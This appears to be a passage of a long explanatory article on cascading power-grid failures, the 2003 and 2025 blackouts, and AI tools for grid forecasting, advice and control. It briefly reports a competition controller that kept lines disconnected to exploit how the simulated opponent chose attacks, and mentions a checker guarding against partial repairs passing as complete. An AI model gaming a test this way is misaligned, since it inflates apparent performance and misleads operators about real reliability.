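In a tightly coupled system, parts have little slack between them, so a failure in one quickly reaches others. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article by Perrow, lists the signs of tight coupling: processes cannot wait, steps have a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and substitutes exist only where designers provided them. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators did not expect or cannot see. Signs include feedback loops, shared connections and reliance on indirect information.

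A system can have either property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but "linear", Perrow's word for the opposite of complex. When part of it fails, people understand what is happening even if they can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Perrow expected "normal accidents" in systems with both properties, where small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw and the damage spreads before anyone understands it.

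Power grids are tightly coupled by this definition because electricity must be produced and consumed at the same time and is rarely economical to store (Brown, *Keeping the Lights On*, 2018). Batteries have become much cheaper since 2018 and add some slack. How tight the coupling is also depends on the kind of problem, since substitutes are easier to find for active power than for reactive power.

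Perrow's chart of systems classed power grids as tightly coupled but linear, like dams rather than nuclear plants. Grid failures should then be fast but easy to understand. The physical events in Ohio fit that description fairly well. A line failed, its power moved to other lines, and anyone with a working display could have followed the sequence. But the description fits the control-room software badly, because the loss of one line in southern Ohio disabled the regional coordinator's analysis of power flows around Cleveland while barely changing the flows themselves.

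The Iberian collapse fits the chart even less well, because Spain's grid in 2025 was both tightly coupled and complex, whatever grids were like in 1984. The steps operators took to calm the oscillations also raised the voltage, and a relay behind a transformer disconnected plants while the voltage on the grid side was normal. ENTSO-E calls the blackout the first of its kind, so no operator had seen the pattern before.

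Even so, neither blackout was a normal accident, a term Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, reserves for cases in which everyone tries very hard to be safe and failures still combine to bring the system down. Perrow excludes the Fukushima nuclear disaster because the plant's owner had ignored warnings. The 2003 blackout does not qualify either, because FirstEnergy had let trees grow under its lines and had no check on an alarm system that had failed before. The 2025 blackout comes closer, because much of the equipment did what its settings required, but disconnections had been rising for years and some plants had protection settings that broke the rules.

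Very few disasters pass such a strict test. Perrow's encyclopedia article also excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. With so few cases, it is hard to check the claim that normal accidents are inevitable. The two properties are more useful than the prediction, because they separate why a failure spreads quickly from why people misread it.

### Can a good organisation make up for tight coupling?

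Another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that ran hazardous technology with few serious accidents. Their examples included aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grid management. They credited these "high-reliability organisations" with putting safety first, learning from near misses, keeping backups and letting people close to a problem act on it.

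In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) object that most of these examples are not tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe largely because it keeps aircraft far apart and divides the sky into sectors, so controllers have time to correct a mistake. The three also think Perrow is too pessimistic. He showed that backups add complexity and can themselves cause accidents, but engineers can also simplify a system or decouple its parts.

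The 2003 blackout supports Perrow's suspicion of backups. When FirstEnergy's spare server took over the main server's programs, the alarm program was still stalled. The relay zone that tripped the Sammis-Star line was also a backup, meant to act when a breaker fails to open.

California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001 provides a test of both theories. The state had already broken up its integrated utilities, which both theories implied would make the grid less reliable. *Systems that Should Have Failed*, by de Bruijne and van Eeten, reports that rolling blackouts occurred on eight days for a total of 27 hours. The energy cut off came to no more than an hour's supply for the state's homes. Staff at the grid operator coped by improvising and making informal deals with other companies in real time. However, line overloads and rule violations showed that the grid was running closer to failure.

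California's experience is good evidence that skilled operators can manage a strained grid, even one split among many companies. Schulman, Roe and colleagues (2004), in *High Reliability and the Management of Critical Infrastructures*, note that earlier research had concentrated on single organisations that controlled their own technology. But California's problem was mainly a months-long power shortage. Operators could see it coming and choose whom to disconnect, so their success is little evidence of how they would handle a cascade that lasts seconds.

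In 2003, FirstEnergy lacked nearly everything that high-reliability researchers recommend, and a better organisation could have used the hour it had to respond. In Spain in 2025, even well-trained operators could not have diagnosed and corrected the final voltage rise in 57 seconds. A better organisation could have helped only earlier, for instance by investigating each unexplained disconnection in the preceding years.

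Perrow also identified a dilemma that good management doesn't remove. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because decisions must be fast and only the centre has a view of the whole system, but if the system is also complex, it needs local control, because only people near the trouble can make sense of it. In a grid, relays make the fastest decisions. They are local, but they follow fixed rules and measure conditions at only one point.

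### Four lines and a vanishing margin

Suppose four identical lines, each with a capacity of 100, share a load of 280, so that each carries 70. If one trips, the other three carry

280 / 3 ≈ 93

each. No line is overloaded, and an operator who looks only for overloads sees nothing wrong. If another line trips, the remaining two must carry 140 each. Both trip, and the customers lose all 280.

The two losses are identical events with very different results, because the first has used up most of the margin. In general, n lines of capacity C can lose k of their number and still carry a load L if

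L ≤ (n − k)C.

The four lines can carry up to 300 in total if they must withstand the loss of one line, but only 200 if they must withstand the loss of two at once. Planning for two losses would mean loading each line to only half its capacity, which is why most grid operators plan for one.

After losing one line, the operators can prepare for another loss by cutting the load from 280 to 200, but this disconnects customers to guard against something that may never happen. Alternatively, they can arm an automatic scheme to cut 80 as soon as a second line trips. This avoids disconnecting customers unnecessarily, but the scheme has to finish before relays disconnect the last two lines.

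How long people have to respond to an overload depends on the relays as much as on the wires. In Ohio, the overloaded Dale-West Canton line lasted about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree. If a relay responds to such an overload as though it were a short circuit, it trips the line within a second or two, leaving people no time to act.

Real lines do not share a load equally, so one neighbouring line may take most of the extra power. The example also leaves out voltage, which spread the Iberian cascade from plant to plant while lines had spare capacity.

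### When each outage causes more

Dobson, Carreras and other researchers have also modelled cascades without tracking individual lines. They treat a cascade as a branching process, the kind of mathematics that describes how a family grows. If each outage causes r more on average, one initial outage leads to r others, those lead to r², and so on. When r is below 1, the expected total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r).

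This gives 2 outages at r = 0.5 and 10 at r = 0.9. The same increase in r adds far more outages when r is close to 1. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total from 2 to about 2.2, while raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20.

These are averages, and most cascades are much smaller. If the number of further outages each outage causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of chance events, the probability that an outage causes no others is e⁻ʳ. At r = 0.9 that is 41 per cent, so about four in ten cascades end with the first outage. A few very long cascades raise the average to 10 outages.

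The value r = 1 is a threshold. According to *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020), the probability of a cascade falls exponentially with its size when r is below 1. At 1, the probability follows a power law and falls much more slowly, so very large cascades are rare but not negligible. Above 1, some cascades stay small and others spread through much of the system.

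The model does not predict which line will fail next or when. It also treats r as constant, although r seems to change in the four-line example because each lost line leaves the remaining lines with less margin.

### How large real cascades become

*Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) uses one North American utility's record of 10,942 automatic line outages over 14 years. It counts outages less than an hour apart as one cascade and, within a cascade, outages less than a minute apart as one generation. Of the 6,687 resulting cascades, 84 per cent stopped after one generation.

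The others became more likely to continue with each generation. In *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage data*, Dobson (2018) fitted the probability that a cascade lasts k generations as proportional to 1/k³·⁰². This implies a 17 per cent chance that a cascade continues after its first generation, 38 per cent after its second, 52 per cent after its third and over 80 per cent after its tenth. A constant r estimated from the early generations would therefore badly underestimate how often long cascades occur.

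The fitted percentages below apply only once a cascade has started, and many of these "cascades" are a single outage.

| Condition | 1 to 3 generations | 4 to 9 generations | 10 or more generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outages | 96.7 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Storms | 87.7 | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| No storms | 97.2 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Peak hours | 94.6 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Other hours | 97.2 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

The figure for storms probably exaggerates how much one outage causes another. If lightning hits two lines 20 minutes apart, the method counts them as one cascade even if neither outage affected the other.

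Cascades also spread to distant lines. In the cascades that continued, Dobson and colleagues found that 23 per cent of the steps between generations were the same line tripping again and 17 per cent involved a neighbouring line. The other 60 per cent went further, so an operator who watched only the lines next to a failed one would miss most of the next failures. Half of all steps covered more than 100 miles along the network.

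Large outages are rarer when they spread quickly. For whole cascades, *Using historical utility outage data to compute overall transmission grid resilience* (2019) reports that the probability of losing k lines falls as 1/k²·⁵⁶, so a ten-line loss is about 360 times rarer than a one-line loss. For outages at the speed of protection relays, *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) reports 1/k⁴·⁰⁹, so a ten-line loss is about 12,000 times rarer than a one-line loss. The comparison is rough because the studies group outages differently, but it suggests that relays usually contain a fault quickly and that most large cascades grow over minutes, when people may still be able to act. The 2003 cascade in Ohio followed this slower pattern until 16:05, but the 2025 cascade in Spain did not.

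Blackouts show a pattern similar to that of line outages, although losing a line does not always mean losing customers. Dobson, Carreras and Newman examined 22 years of records from the eastern and western North American grids and found that blackout sizes follow a power law. Large blackouts are far more common than they would be if components failed independently.

Carreras and colleagues conjecture that grids move towards the threshold at r = 1 by themselves. Rising demand uses up the margin, failures prompt companies to strengthen the grid, and the stronger grid lets them serve more demand. In their simulations, upgrading lines that broke the N-1 rule reduced the number of small blackouts but did not make large ones less likely. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* says it is unclear how such a process would work. A power law in blackout sizes is also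 weak evidence for the process, because storms and other causes of damage vary enormously in size too.

### Ways to loosen the coupling

Engineers can't make electricity wait, but they can reduce how often one failure causes another. In the branching model, this means lowering r.

Margin is the simplest method, because it works without anyone detecting or deciding anything. For line overloads, margin is unused capacity, as in the four-line example. For voltage, it is the gap between the highest voltage operators allow and the level at which plants disconnect. In Spain, this gap was very small. Margin costs money every day, even though the failure it guards against may be years away.

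Faster voltage control reduces the effect of each trip. If the remaining plants absorb more reactive power within a fraction of a second, the voltage rises less and fewer of them reach their limits. In Albustami and Taha's simulated collapse, no plant tripped when the renewable plants regulated voltage.

Relay settings can let equipment ride through a brief disturbance. If a plant waits a second before tripping on high voltage, the voltage may already have fallen. In a simulation, more renewable plants tripped before the grid separated when the delay was shorter. But too long a delay is dangerous, because high voltage damages insulation and a short circuit can destroy equipment.

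Automatic load shedding restores some margin after a failure, but it has to be large enough and finish before more equipment trips. In New York and Ontario in 2003, it could not keep up with the loss of power plants.

Direct-current links loosen the coupling between grids. Generators joined by alternating-current lines must turn in step, whereas converters at each end of a direct-current link control how much power crosses it. These links join the three main grids of the United States, and Physics Today's *What's wrong with the electric grid* describes the coupling between those grids as much looser than that within them. However, looser coupling also means that neighbouring grids provide each other with less automatic support.

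As a last resort, operators or automatic devices can split a grid into islands before disturbances pull it apart. This works best if planners choose the boundaries in advance, so that each island has enough generation and voltage control for its own customers.

### Why the 2003 cascade stopped where it did

On 14 August 2003, relays cut the grid wherever their settings were reached, which split it into unplanned islands. Most of the north-eastern island went dark, but the same cuts protected the rest of the eastern grid. Once the last alternating-current connections opened, the power swings had no path further south or west.

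The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force gave two other reasons. Disturbances weaken with distance, so relays farther from Ohio measured smaller changes in voltage and current, until the changes were too small to trip anything. Strong networks also acted as barriers. AEP's 765-kilovolt lines and PJM's 500-kilovolt lines could absorb the swings, while the cascade travelled through western Ohio and Michigan, which had the fewest lines. As in the four-line example, when there are fewer lines, each remaining line has to carry more of the lost power.

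Some areas inside the blackout region also survived because generation and demand happened to match or because load shedding balanced them in time. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces formed one such island. Large hydroelectric plants and a connection to Québec helped keep about half the demand in western New York supplied. Direct-current links from Québec delivered power to New York and New England throughout.

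Separation protected the neighbours in 2025 too. A small area of south-west France lost power very briefly, but the rest of the European grid had no significant disturbance, according to ENTSO-E. When the lines across the Pyrenees opened, the cascade could not spread further north, but Spain and Portugal could no longer get support from France.

### When a defence makes things worse

Each automatic defence responds to a particular measurement and is designed for a particular kind of trouble. Load shedding triggered by falling frequency is designed for a shortage of generation, which was largely the problem in the north-eastern island in 2003. Iberia also had a shortage in the last seconds of the 2025 collapse, but its voltage was already too high.

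Disconnecting customers then raised the voltage further, because lines absorb less reactive power when they carry less current. Cutting the current on a line by a fifth, for example, reduces the reactive power it absorbs to 0.8², or 64 per cent, of what it was. If the higher voltage causes more plants to disconnect, the frequency falls again and the relays cut off more customers.

Load shedding triggered by low voltage is a different defence and would have suited Ohio. Other measures are just as specific.

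| Measure | Trouble it corrects | When it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Load shedding on low frequency | Too little generation | Voltage is already too high |
| Connecting shunt reactors | High voltage | Voltage is about to fall |
| Reconnecting lines | Overloads and oscillations | Lines are lightly loaded and voltage is high |
| Longer relay delays | Brief disturbances | There is a real fault |
| Splitting into islands | Power swings between regions | An island lacks generation or voltage control |

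Adding defences is therefore not enough, and someone also has to work out how they behave together in conditions they were not designed for. After the 2003 blackout, the Task Force found that companies had not coordinated the settings of line relays, generator protection and load shedding to limit a cascade. ENTSO-E's expert panel found much the same lack of coordination between plant protection and voltage control in Spain.

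### What changed after each blackout

The main American reform was a law, the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which allowed FERC to approve an organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC in 2006, and the first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

The new rules dealt with several failures from 2003. Companies must now keep trees a minimum distance from major transmission lines. They must also generally set relays on those lines not to trip below 150 per cent of the line's emergency rating, even when voltage falls to 85 per cent of normal. The Task Force estimated that Sammis-Star was carrying about 120 per cent of FirstEnergy's rating before it tripped, with voltage at about 91 per cent. A relay that met the later rule would probably have kept the line in service, though the unusually high reactive power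 that afternoon makes this less certain.

The standards have not ended cascades. In September 2011, the loss of one 500-kilovolt line in Arizona led within 11 minutes to a blackout affecting about 2.7 million customers in the south-western United States and Mexico. FERC and NERC again found that operators knew too little about conditions on neighbouring grids. Insurance Journal (2013) observed, ten years after the Ohio failure, that some aspects of reliability had improved enormously, but that countries were also linking their grids more closely. Closer links let operators call on more help, but they also let a disturbance spread further.

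Spain's most important change affects the renewable plants that ran at a fixed power factor. The regulator, the CNMC, reformed the voltage-control service so that these plants and storage facilities can follow real-time targets from Red Eléctrica. The service began on 17 March 2026, and a plant must pass technical tests before it can take part.

*Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (Acosta, 2026) reports that Red Eléctrica had enabled 15 of a possible 32.5 gigawatts of renewable capacity (46 per cent) by 30 October 2026. The CNMC had counted an increase of 5 gigawatts in three months. It also found that Red Eléctrica was scheduling fewer gas-fired plants for voltage control, a costly precaution that the company had stepped up after the blackout.

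Acosta points out that enabled capacity is not always in use. A solar plant's ability to help also depends on its settings, its location and how fast it responds. A plant that holds a voltage target by itself can respond within a second, but one that waits for Red Eléctrica to notice a problem and send a new instruction could be too late for a voltage rise like the one on 28 April. Eighteen months after the blackout, more than half of the eligible capacity had yet to qualify for the new service.

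## AI in grid operation, from forecasting to direct control

Relays, voltage regulators and automatic load shedding acted without human approval long before grid engineers had machine learning. Each follows a rule that an engineer wrote, such as "trip at 242 kilovolts". Anyone can read the rule, test the device just below and just above that voltage, and know how it will behave.

In a learned system, engineers choose a model with many adjustable numbers instead of writing the rule themselves. Training sets those numbers from examples or by trial and error. Such a model can pick up patterns that no engineer could write down, but people have to judge it mostly by testing it on sample cases. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a survey of switching software by Great Britain's grid operator, reports that learned models are hard to interpret, become less accurate in conditions missing from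 their training data, and perform poorly when the network changes.

Optimisation software falls between the two. An engineer specifies a goal and a set of limits, and a solver searches for the best answer within those limits. Grid companies often call this AI, although it doesn't learn from data.

A system's authority over the grid does not depend on whether it uses machine learning. A relay has full authority over its breaker but uses no machine learning, while a large neural network that forecasts solar output does not operate any switches. The highest level of authority is closed-loop control, in which software acts on the grid without a person approving each action.

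| Use | What the software produces | Who acts on it | Learned systems in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Expected demand, wind or solar output | Operators and planners | In service |
| Detecting faults and sorting alarms | A warning, or a shorter list of warnings | Operators, or a relay if engineers connect one | Mostly emerging |
| Advice | Proposed actions and their predicted effects | Operators, who approve each action | Mostly trials, though conventional optimisers are in service |
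| Closed-loop control | Commands to equipment | Nobody approves them one by one | Tested mainly in simulation |

### Forecasting

NESO's control room uses a machine-learning program called Quartz Solar to forecast solar output. Older methods rely on weather models that update only every few hours, so they often miss fast-moving cloud. Quartz Solar adds live satellite images to the weather data and can forecast output days ahead. Its non-profit developer, Open Climate Fix, reports in *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* that it is 2.8 times as accurate as NESO's earlier tools and halves large errors. The developer expects savings of £30 million a year because NESO can keep less generation in reserve, according to pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025).

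Halving one error does not halve the reserve, however. Suppose the typical errors in the solar and demand forecasts are both 500 megawatts and are independent. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the typical total error is

√(500² + 500²) ≈ 707 megawatts.

Halving the solar error reduces the total error by about a fifth, to √(250² + 500²) ≈ 559 megawatts. An operator who holds reserve in proportion to the total error could cut that reserve by the same fraction.

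Operators decide how to use a forecast, so it needs no approval. A bad forecast can still do harm if it leads them to hold too little reserve.

Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that forecasting is also one of the main uses of AI in the United States, along with deciding which equipment to maintain first. Uneven results and poor records hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

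### Detecting faults and sorting alarms

A broken wire lying on dry ground can start a fire or kill someone, but it may draw less current than a few houses, so a relay set to allow normal load will not trip. Arcing where the wire touches the ground distorts the shape of the current wave. Engineers can train a neural network to tell such faults from harmless events, such as motors starting, using recordings of both. The network takes in short stretches of measured current and estimates whether there is a fault. Engineers decide whether the same network only raises an alarm or also trips the line.

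*Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, a report by the relay committee of the engineering association IEEE (PSRC), classes this use as emerging. It puts machine-learning detection of slow voltage instability in the same category. That method uses synchrophasors, which are measurements stamped with a precise time so that engineers can compare distant parts of the grid at the same instant.

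Fault detectors need very low error rates because they check so often. If a detector checks a healthy line once a second and is wrong once in 1,000 checks, it raises about 86 false alarms a day. Requiring several positive results in a row removes most of these if the errors are independent, but it delays detecting real faults.

Alarm-sorting software takes the messages that the energy management system already produces, groups alarms that probably share a cause, and puts the most urgent first. The agenda for EPRI's 2026 webinars for grid operators included an alarm-management application called aLLarMa, along with AI tools for weather displays and planning studies. This shows that developers are working on alarm sorting, but not that any control room relies on it. Operators would still approve every action, but the software would influence which problems they saw first.

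### Advising operators: the Dutch switching tool

The best-documented advisory tool is GridOptions, which TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, uses to plan switching at substations. In a substation, lines, generators and customers connect to metal bars called busbars. Opening a switch between two busbars splits the substation electrically in two, which changes the paths power can take and may relieve an overloaded line. Switching costs very little compared with paying one plant to produce less and another to produce more.

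The number of combinations makes this difficult. If each of ten connections can go on either of two busbars, there are 2⁹ = 512 arrangements, since swapping the two busbars changes nothing. For several substations, the total is the product of the number of arrangements at each.

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version of the software that covers nine substations. Each evening, the software takes in TenneT's grid model and power forecasts for the next day. It calculates the hourly flow on every line for every permitted arrangement of the substations, both with the grid intact and with each element lost in turn. To save time, it uses the DC approximation, which treats voltage as constant and ignores reactive power. It then discards arrangements that would overload a line and favours those that work for many hours in a row.

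Next, the software maps the day, with each point representing one arrangement at one hour. Each step to the next hour carries a penalty that rises with line loading and the number of switches to operate. A standard route-finding method finds the path through the day with the lowest total penalty. Repeating this with different penalty weights produces many plans, from which the software selects 20 to 30 varied ones. It checks these with a full alternating-current calculation and displays them in a table, and the operator picks one or none.

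TenneT reported that fairly simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. But the full search was too slow for daily use, and a set of unfamiliar plans every evening would have overwhelmed the operators. TenneT therefore began with a fixed shortlist, which its staff planned to update about once a month. Each day, the software recalculated only the effects of those plans.

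*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission operator's control room. Viebahn helped write both this paper and the one that first described GridOptions, and the tool described there contains no learned model. The 2025 paper also argues that operators are less likely to rely on the software too much or too little if it presents evidence for and against several options instead of a single recommendation. That is plausible, but TenneT compared the tool's plans with those its operators usually considered. To show whether the advice helps, it would have to compare the decisions operators make with and without the tool.

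### Conventional search can still beat newer methods

*Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) tests another conventional method on real TenneT data. The method searches for the best switching plans for a whole day, judged on four measures: the worst line loading after any single failure, the number of busbar switches open at once, the number of changes during the day, and the hours spent away from the normal arrangement.

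With 100 possible arrangements in each of 24 hours, there are 100²⁴, or 10⁴⁸, possible plans. Operators want few changes, however, and a plan with at most two changes divides the day into at most three blocks. There are only

1 + 23 + 253 = 277

ways to place zero, one or two changes among the 23 points between hours. A plan is only as safe as its worst block, so the software can find the best arrangement for each block separately. It never has to go through all the combinations.

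For a very congested day, the method found every best trade-off in under three minutes, once the line flows had been calculated. An evolutionary search, which keeps modifying and recombining its best plans, missed some plans that needed few changes and avoided all overloads. Neither method learns, but developers of learned planners can compare their results with these known best answers. The calculation uses the DC approximation, however, and Groeneveld and colleagues point out that a plan without overloads in it may still have problems with voltage, stability or relay settings.

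The same gap exists across the market. NESO's staff and consultants interviewed six software vendors and nine grid operators, and found that switching-advice tools were partly in use at 13 operators, but none had fully built one into its live control systems. Usually a support team ran the software and passed its advice to the control room. No product could handle overloads, voltage and stability together, automatically and at scale. Only a handful of operators had begun to use machine learning for this purpose. The savings could still be large, since one North American tool had cut congestion costs by $100 million.

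### Trials with more ambitious assistants

The European research project AI4REALNET is developing an assistant, AINETUS, that includes learned components. According to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, AINETUS takes in control-room measurements, identifies congestion and recommends actions. It is also meant to alert the operator when poor data prevent it from working by itself. As of February 2026, the project planned to combine the components that April on a virtual machine at RTE, France's transmission operator (AI4REALNET, 2026). The project runs until March 2027, and the software is now open source.

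NESO is also working with Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company, on software to improve the instructions its control room sends to power plants and batteries. NESO expects the software to lower costs and make the grid more reliable. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools for grid operation and real-time operator support.

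Grid operators describe these tools as aids for human operators. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a paper by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents machine learning as a way to give operators faster information and recommendations. In October 2026, PJM's chief strategy officer wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" (Khan, 2026). PJM already uses an AI tool for planning work, to review applications to connect new power plants.

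Surveys can give a different impression because "control" can mean many things. The UK government lists tools to "control and operate the grid" among the AI uses that companies reported. The phrase could describe anything from a forecast on an operator's screen to a program that switches batteries by itself.

### Language-model agents for grid analysis

Several research groups have connected language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to the programs engineers use to calculate power flows. *GridMind* (2025) shows the usual design. An engineer asks a question in ordinary language, such as what would happen if a certain line failed. The model plans the steps, and a conventional solver does the arithmetic. Before the model explains the result, *GridMind* also checks that the solver reached a valid answer, with supply and demand matching to within one part in 10,000 of the reference power.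 The engineer decides what to do with the answer.

These agents do well on routine requests. *PowerDAG* (2026) tested one on 150 questions about local distribution grids. The agent looks up similar solved examples and checks that each step has the inputs it needs before running it. With GPT-5.5 it got 3 questions wrong at the first attempt (98 per cent correct), and with Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open model, it got 11 wrong (92.67 per cent correct).

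Repairing a faulty grid is harder. In one experiment in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), an agent had to change test grids until they stayed within all limits. A separate program recalculated each result so that a partial repair could not pass as a complete one.

| Size of test grid | Repair rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 61.5 per cent | 38.5 per cent |
| 30 buses | 46.2 per cent | 53.8 per cent |
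| 57 buses | 23.1 per cent | 76.9 per cent |

The percentages match 8, 6 and 3 successes out of 13, so the samples may be very small. On the largest grid, the agent removed about half of the 321 violations, so many "failures" were partial repairs. Some runs also hit a cap on the number of steps. A newer model or a higher cap might improve the results a lot, but the drop in success rate on larger grids matters because a national grid has thousands of buses.

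Other tests suggest where the agents go wrong. *RestoreBench* (2026) gave them 46 grid models that each needed one or more corrections before the power-flow calculation had a solution. Agents that could use a simulator generally did better than a plain chatbot, but some proposed invalid actions or ran out of time. In *PowerBench* (2026), leading AI models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled to compare several. Many found the evidence they needed but reasoned badly from it.

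### Learning to switch lines

Much of the evidence on learned closed-loop control of transmission grids comes from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that RTE started in 2019. Each entry controls a simulated grid, usually in five-minute steps. At every step it receives the state of the grid and, without human approval, may switch lines, reconfigure substations or, in later editions, change the output of power plants. A line that stays overloaded for several steps trips, and the run ends if the grid collapses.

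Many entries use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in the simulator and learns to favour those that score well. The 2022 winner adapted AlphaZero, a board-game method that searches ahead through possible moves. Entries that relied on expert rules and brute-force search also took several top-three places over the years.

*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) compared these approaches on a small grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Each test lasted up to 8,064 steps, or 28 days at five minutes a step.

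| Controller | Average steps survived | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network, an early learning method | 89 | 1.1 per cent |
| No action at all | 847 | 10.5 per cent |
| Learned changes to plant output | 1,670 | 20.7 per cent |
| Learned switching | 3,250 | 40.3 per cent |
| Learned switching, trained in stages | 4,130 | 51.2 per cent |
| Learned switching with hand-written rules | 7,403 | 91.8 per cent |
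| AlphaZero-style search | 7,486 | 92.8 per cent |
| The same search, rewarded only for survival | 7,937 | 98.4 per cent |

The worst learned controller brought the grid down almost ten times sooner than doing nothing. The best one nearly solved the test, although the last three figures average the best result from each of four training runs, which overstates typical performance. Looking ahead seems to have mattered more than learning, since search without learned guidance still kept the grid running for 7,220 steps on average.

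Zetto and colleagues also found that the program learned fastest and most steadily when its only input was how heavily each line was loaded. Adding other data, including voltages, slowed its learning. This makes sense in a test about overloaded lines, but the finding would be a poor guide to a failure like Spain's, where lines had spare capacity.

### Why average survival hides blackouts

The 98.4 per cent average is the share of steps completed, not the share of runs that avoided a blackout. The average controller lost 127 of its 8,064 steps. If failed runs lost half their steps on average, or 4,032, then about 3 per cent of runs ended in a blackout.

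*A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer, 2026) reports both the share of time steps survived and the share of runs completed without a blackout. The second is more useful to a grid operator. Its neural networks represent the grid as connected points and were tested on runs held back from training. The best version survived 99.3 per cent of steps but completed only 96.7 per cent of runs, blacking out the grid in one run out of 30. Another version survived 94.3 per cent of steps and failed in 13.3 per cent of runs.

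### A larger grid, and a controller that does not learn

The 2026 edition of the challenge used a harder test, with 118 buses, 186 lines and 62 generators. Each run simulated a week in which an opponent disconnected lines without warning. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a competing controller whose final version contained no learned decision rule.

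At each step, approximate calculations propose a set of promising actions. When the grid is under strain, the controller simulates each one ten minutes ahead with a full alternating-current model and picks the action with the lowest cost. The cost gives a small credit for spare capacity and a large penalty for overloads. If ρ is a line's load divided by its limit, the line contributes

−(1 − ρ)² when ρ is below 1, and at least 200(ρ − 1)² when it is above.

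A line at 90 per cent of its limit therefore receives a credit of 0.01, while one at 110 per cent receives a penalty of at least 2. It would take at least 200 lines at 90 per cent to offset that one overload.

The controller failed to complete 19 of the 208 weeks in the final test, or 9.1 per cent. Given the sample size, the underlying failure rate could plausibly be from 6 to 14 per cent. The team also ran 764 weeks on its own computers to learn which parts of the controller mattered.

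| Controller | Weeks completed, of 764 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 | 7.6 per cent |
| Without deliberately disconnected lines | 679 | 11.1 per cent |
| Without its main power-dispatch optimiser | 631 | 17.4 per cent |
| No action at all | 152 | 80.1 per cent |
| Only reconnecting lines | 92 | 88.0 per cent |
| The dispatch optimiser alone | 70 | 90.8 per cent |

The optimiser by itself did worse than taking no action, mostly because it proposed changes in plant output that the plants could not deliver. But it was the most valuable part of the full controller, where a simulation had to confirm each proposal first.

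The controller deliberately kept one line disconnected in each region because the simulated opponent cancelled an attack if any of its possible targets there was already out of service. Without this trick, the number of attacks across the 764 weeks rose from 62 to 2,378. The controller still completed 89 per cent of the weeks, so its success did not depend mainly on the trick. On a real grid, disconnecting a line would not prevent storm damage, and it would leave the grid with less margin.

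Krame Kadurha and colleagues had tried learned components in earlier versions. A model that proposed extra actions brought no detectable gain, and one that ranked actions only matched the hand-written ranking. A model that chose actions directly performed worse after training than before. Models trained to predict which actions would keep the grid running longer did only slightly better than chance. The team limits these findings to the models it tried. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) reports a similar result on a 118-bus grid, where its learned method beat a standard learning method but not a specialised switching agent from an earlier competition.

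Krame Kadurha and colleagues did, however, use Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to help write the controller's code. Learned systems may therefore affect grid control by helping to write conventional software, which engineers can at least read and test before they install it.

The controller made 99 per cent of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds and its slowest in 10.2 seconds, easily fast enough for five-minute steps. But steps of that length cannot represent a 57-second voltage rise or a 27-second cascade, so the competitions test how well software manages congestion over hours and days, not how it would act in a collapse.

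Because the test is deliberately harsh, a failure rate of 9 per cent a week does not necessarily mean that the controller would black out a real grid every 11 weeks. Even so, the evidence falls far short of what an operator would need. If a controller runs for n weeks without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its true weekly failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in ten years, or 520 weeks, they would need about 1,560 weeks without a failure. They can easily simulate those 30 years, but the result is reliable only if the simulator accurately represents the real grid.

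### What the rules require

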